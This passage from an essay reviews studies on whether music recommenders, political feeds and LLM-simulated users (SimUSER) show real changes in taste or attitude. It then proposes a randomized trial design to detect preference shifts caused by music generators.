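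The trance group seemed to like its mixes somewhat more, but the group that heard many genres was more curious. After each mix, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks, for no extra pay. A median of 15 people in the many-genre group did so, compared with 9 in the trance group. People in the many-genre group sometimes explored music that most of the group had disliked, so it would be a mistake for a service to treat their curiosity as enjoyment, although it might still be a good sign that they were open to something new.

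The design addresses the problem on the short-video platform. The participants used Spotify for their own listening, so the researchers put the playlists on YouTube to keep Spotify's recommender from learning from the experiment. Otherwise, Spotify might have kept recommending electronic music after the mixes stopped, and the researchers could have mistaken a change in recommendations for a change in taste.

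Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, studied actual listening, but without this precaution. More than 300 people used a tool to explore a genre of their choice in four sessions over six weeks. The tool scored each song as

*score = w × match with the user's taste + (1 − w) × how typical it is of the genre*

and from the second session onwards, people could set *w* themselves with a slider. At random, the researchers made the first playlist either highly personalized (*w* = 0.8) or highly typical of the genre (*w* = 0.2). This influenced where people set the slider in the second session, but the effect faded as they began to explore in different directions.

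Over the six weeks, people's most-played Spotify tracks moved somewhat closer to the genre they had chosen. This change in behaviour outside the tool is more persuasive than a questionnaire alone. But the tool saved its playlists to people's Spotify accounts, so playing them could directly change the list of top tracks, and those plays could also influence Spotify's recommendations. Everyone in the study also used the tool and had picked a genre to explore, so some of them might have moved towards that genre without it.

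The two studies suggest that a few weeks of recommendations can make people more willing to hear an unfamiliar kind of music, and perhaps lead them to play more of it. Neither can establish that recommendations caused a lasting change in what people enjoy.

### Political feeds and simulated users

Researchers have tested more carefully whether feeds change political attitudes, with mixed results. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't change detectably. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) re-ranked people's feeds on X for ten days and found that seeing fewer posts hostile to political opponents made people feel slightly warmer towards those opponents. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that switching users from X's chronological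 feed to its algorithmic one for seven weeks made their views on some issues more conservative, while switching users the other way had no comparable effect. This may be partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after leaving the algorithmic feed. These results may not apply to taste, where the effects could be larger or smaller. Political views may be harder to change than a liking for an unfamiliar kind of music, because they are tied to group loyalty and also shaped by news, family and campaigns. But a political post can change someone's mind with a fact or an argument, whereas a song usually has to be enjoyable to change someone's taste.

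Simulated users might avoid the cost and delay of such experiments. In *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025), a language model plays the users of a recommender. The model reads a real person's past ratings and infers an age, occupation and personality that fit those ratings. The researchers also give each simulated user a level of pickiness, because language models otherwise tend to like too many things. The simulated user then browses, rates films, remembers what it has seen and decides when to leave. In one test, each simulated user was given lists of films, half of which its human counterpart had rated, and had to identify those films. The simulated users were right 79% of the time.

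This is useful for predicting how people will react to a new page layout or ranking, but it isn't evidence about changes in taste. The test checks whether a simulated user matches a real person's past, so a simulation could pass it perfectly and still be wrong about how that person would change. If a simulated Ines came to prefer dance after six months of remixes, the change would come from the memory the designers gave her and whatever the language model had learned about how people in general behave. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* describes the general trade-off between simulations, which depend on assumptions that may not hold outside them, and experiments on real platforms, which are usually short.

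Simulated users could still help researchers prepare an experiment with real ones. Researchers could give half of the simulated users a known change of taste and check whether the planned measurements detect it.

### A trial that would identify a preference shift

A fuller version of the trial suggested earlier could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning people with similar starting tastes to three versions of the same music app:

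- a generator that learns from each listener and makes songs for her
- a recommender that learns from the same reactions and selects from a full catalogue
- a plain catalogue that people search for themselves, with no personalization

Comparing the generator with the plain catalogue would show its whole effect on taste. A recommender might change people's tastes just as much, so the generator would also have to be compared with the recommender to show how much of the effect comes from making songs rather than selecting them. Each group would need a separate model, because with a shared one, the responses of one group could affect the music another group hears.

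The researchers would test participants' tastes on their own website, before the trial and after six months of listening. The test songs would be new to every participant, and the website would show no predictions, rankings or artists' names. Participants would first choose from short written descriptions of the songs. They would then hear all the songs in random order, rate how much they enjoyed each one, and choose ten to keep. The choices from descriptions would depend partly on what people believed about each style, but differences in knowledge should matter much less once everyone had heard every song.

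All participants would then use the plain catalogue for a three-month break, and the researchers would delete everything the systems had learned. Participants would also have to agree to avoid recommendations on other services, or at least to start new accounts there, so that their old profiles didn't continue the treatment. The researchers would then repeat the test with new songs.

| Cause of the difference between groups | Plays in the app | Choices from descriptions | Enjoyment after hearing the songs | Enjoyment after the break |
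|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different menu | Differ | Same | Same | Same |
| New information | Differ | Differ | Same | Same |
| Salience or habit | Differ | May differ | Same, or briefly different | Same |
| A changed taste | Differ | Differ | Differ | Still differ |

Averages could hide a change even in this trial. Suppose the generator leads half of its listeners towards dance, raising their ratings of dance songs by 10 points, and leads the other half away from it, lowering theirs by 10. The average rating would stay the same even though every listener's taste had changed. The researchers should therefore also compare how far individual ratings moved in each group, in either direction. Ratings vary somewhat from one test to the next anyway, but this should affect all three groups equally.

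A second random choice would show whether the music caused the change in taste. A system that follows its listener will play more dance music to someone who is growing fond of it, so a match between her queue and her new taste is weak evidence that the queue changed her taste. In both personalized groups, the researchers could reserve a tenth of each person's queue for one unfamiliar style, chosen at random. If people who were assigned a style came to enjoy it more than people who weren't, the exposure must have caused the difference.

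The trial would need nearly 1,100 people in each group at the final test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, about the effect of 16 plays of music in the Bohlen-Pierce scale. About 175 per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3. Nearly a fifth of Porcaro and colleagues' participants didn't complete the last questionnaire, and a longer trial would probably lose more. The researchers should pay people who stop using the app to keep taking the tests. If those who disliked the generated songs dropped out of the results, the remaining listeners would appear to have grown fonder of the songs.

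The plain-catalogue group would also provide the baseline needed to penalize a recommender for shifting users' tastes. But it could not show what people's tastes would have been if they had never used a recommender, because nearly everyone in the trial would already have used one for years.
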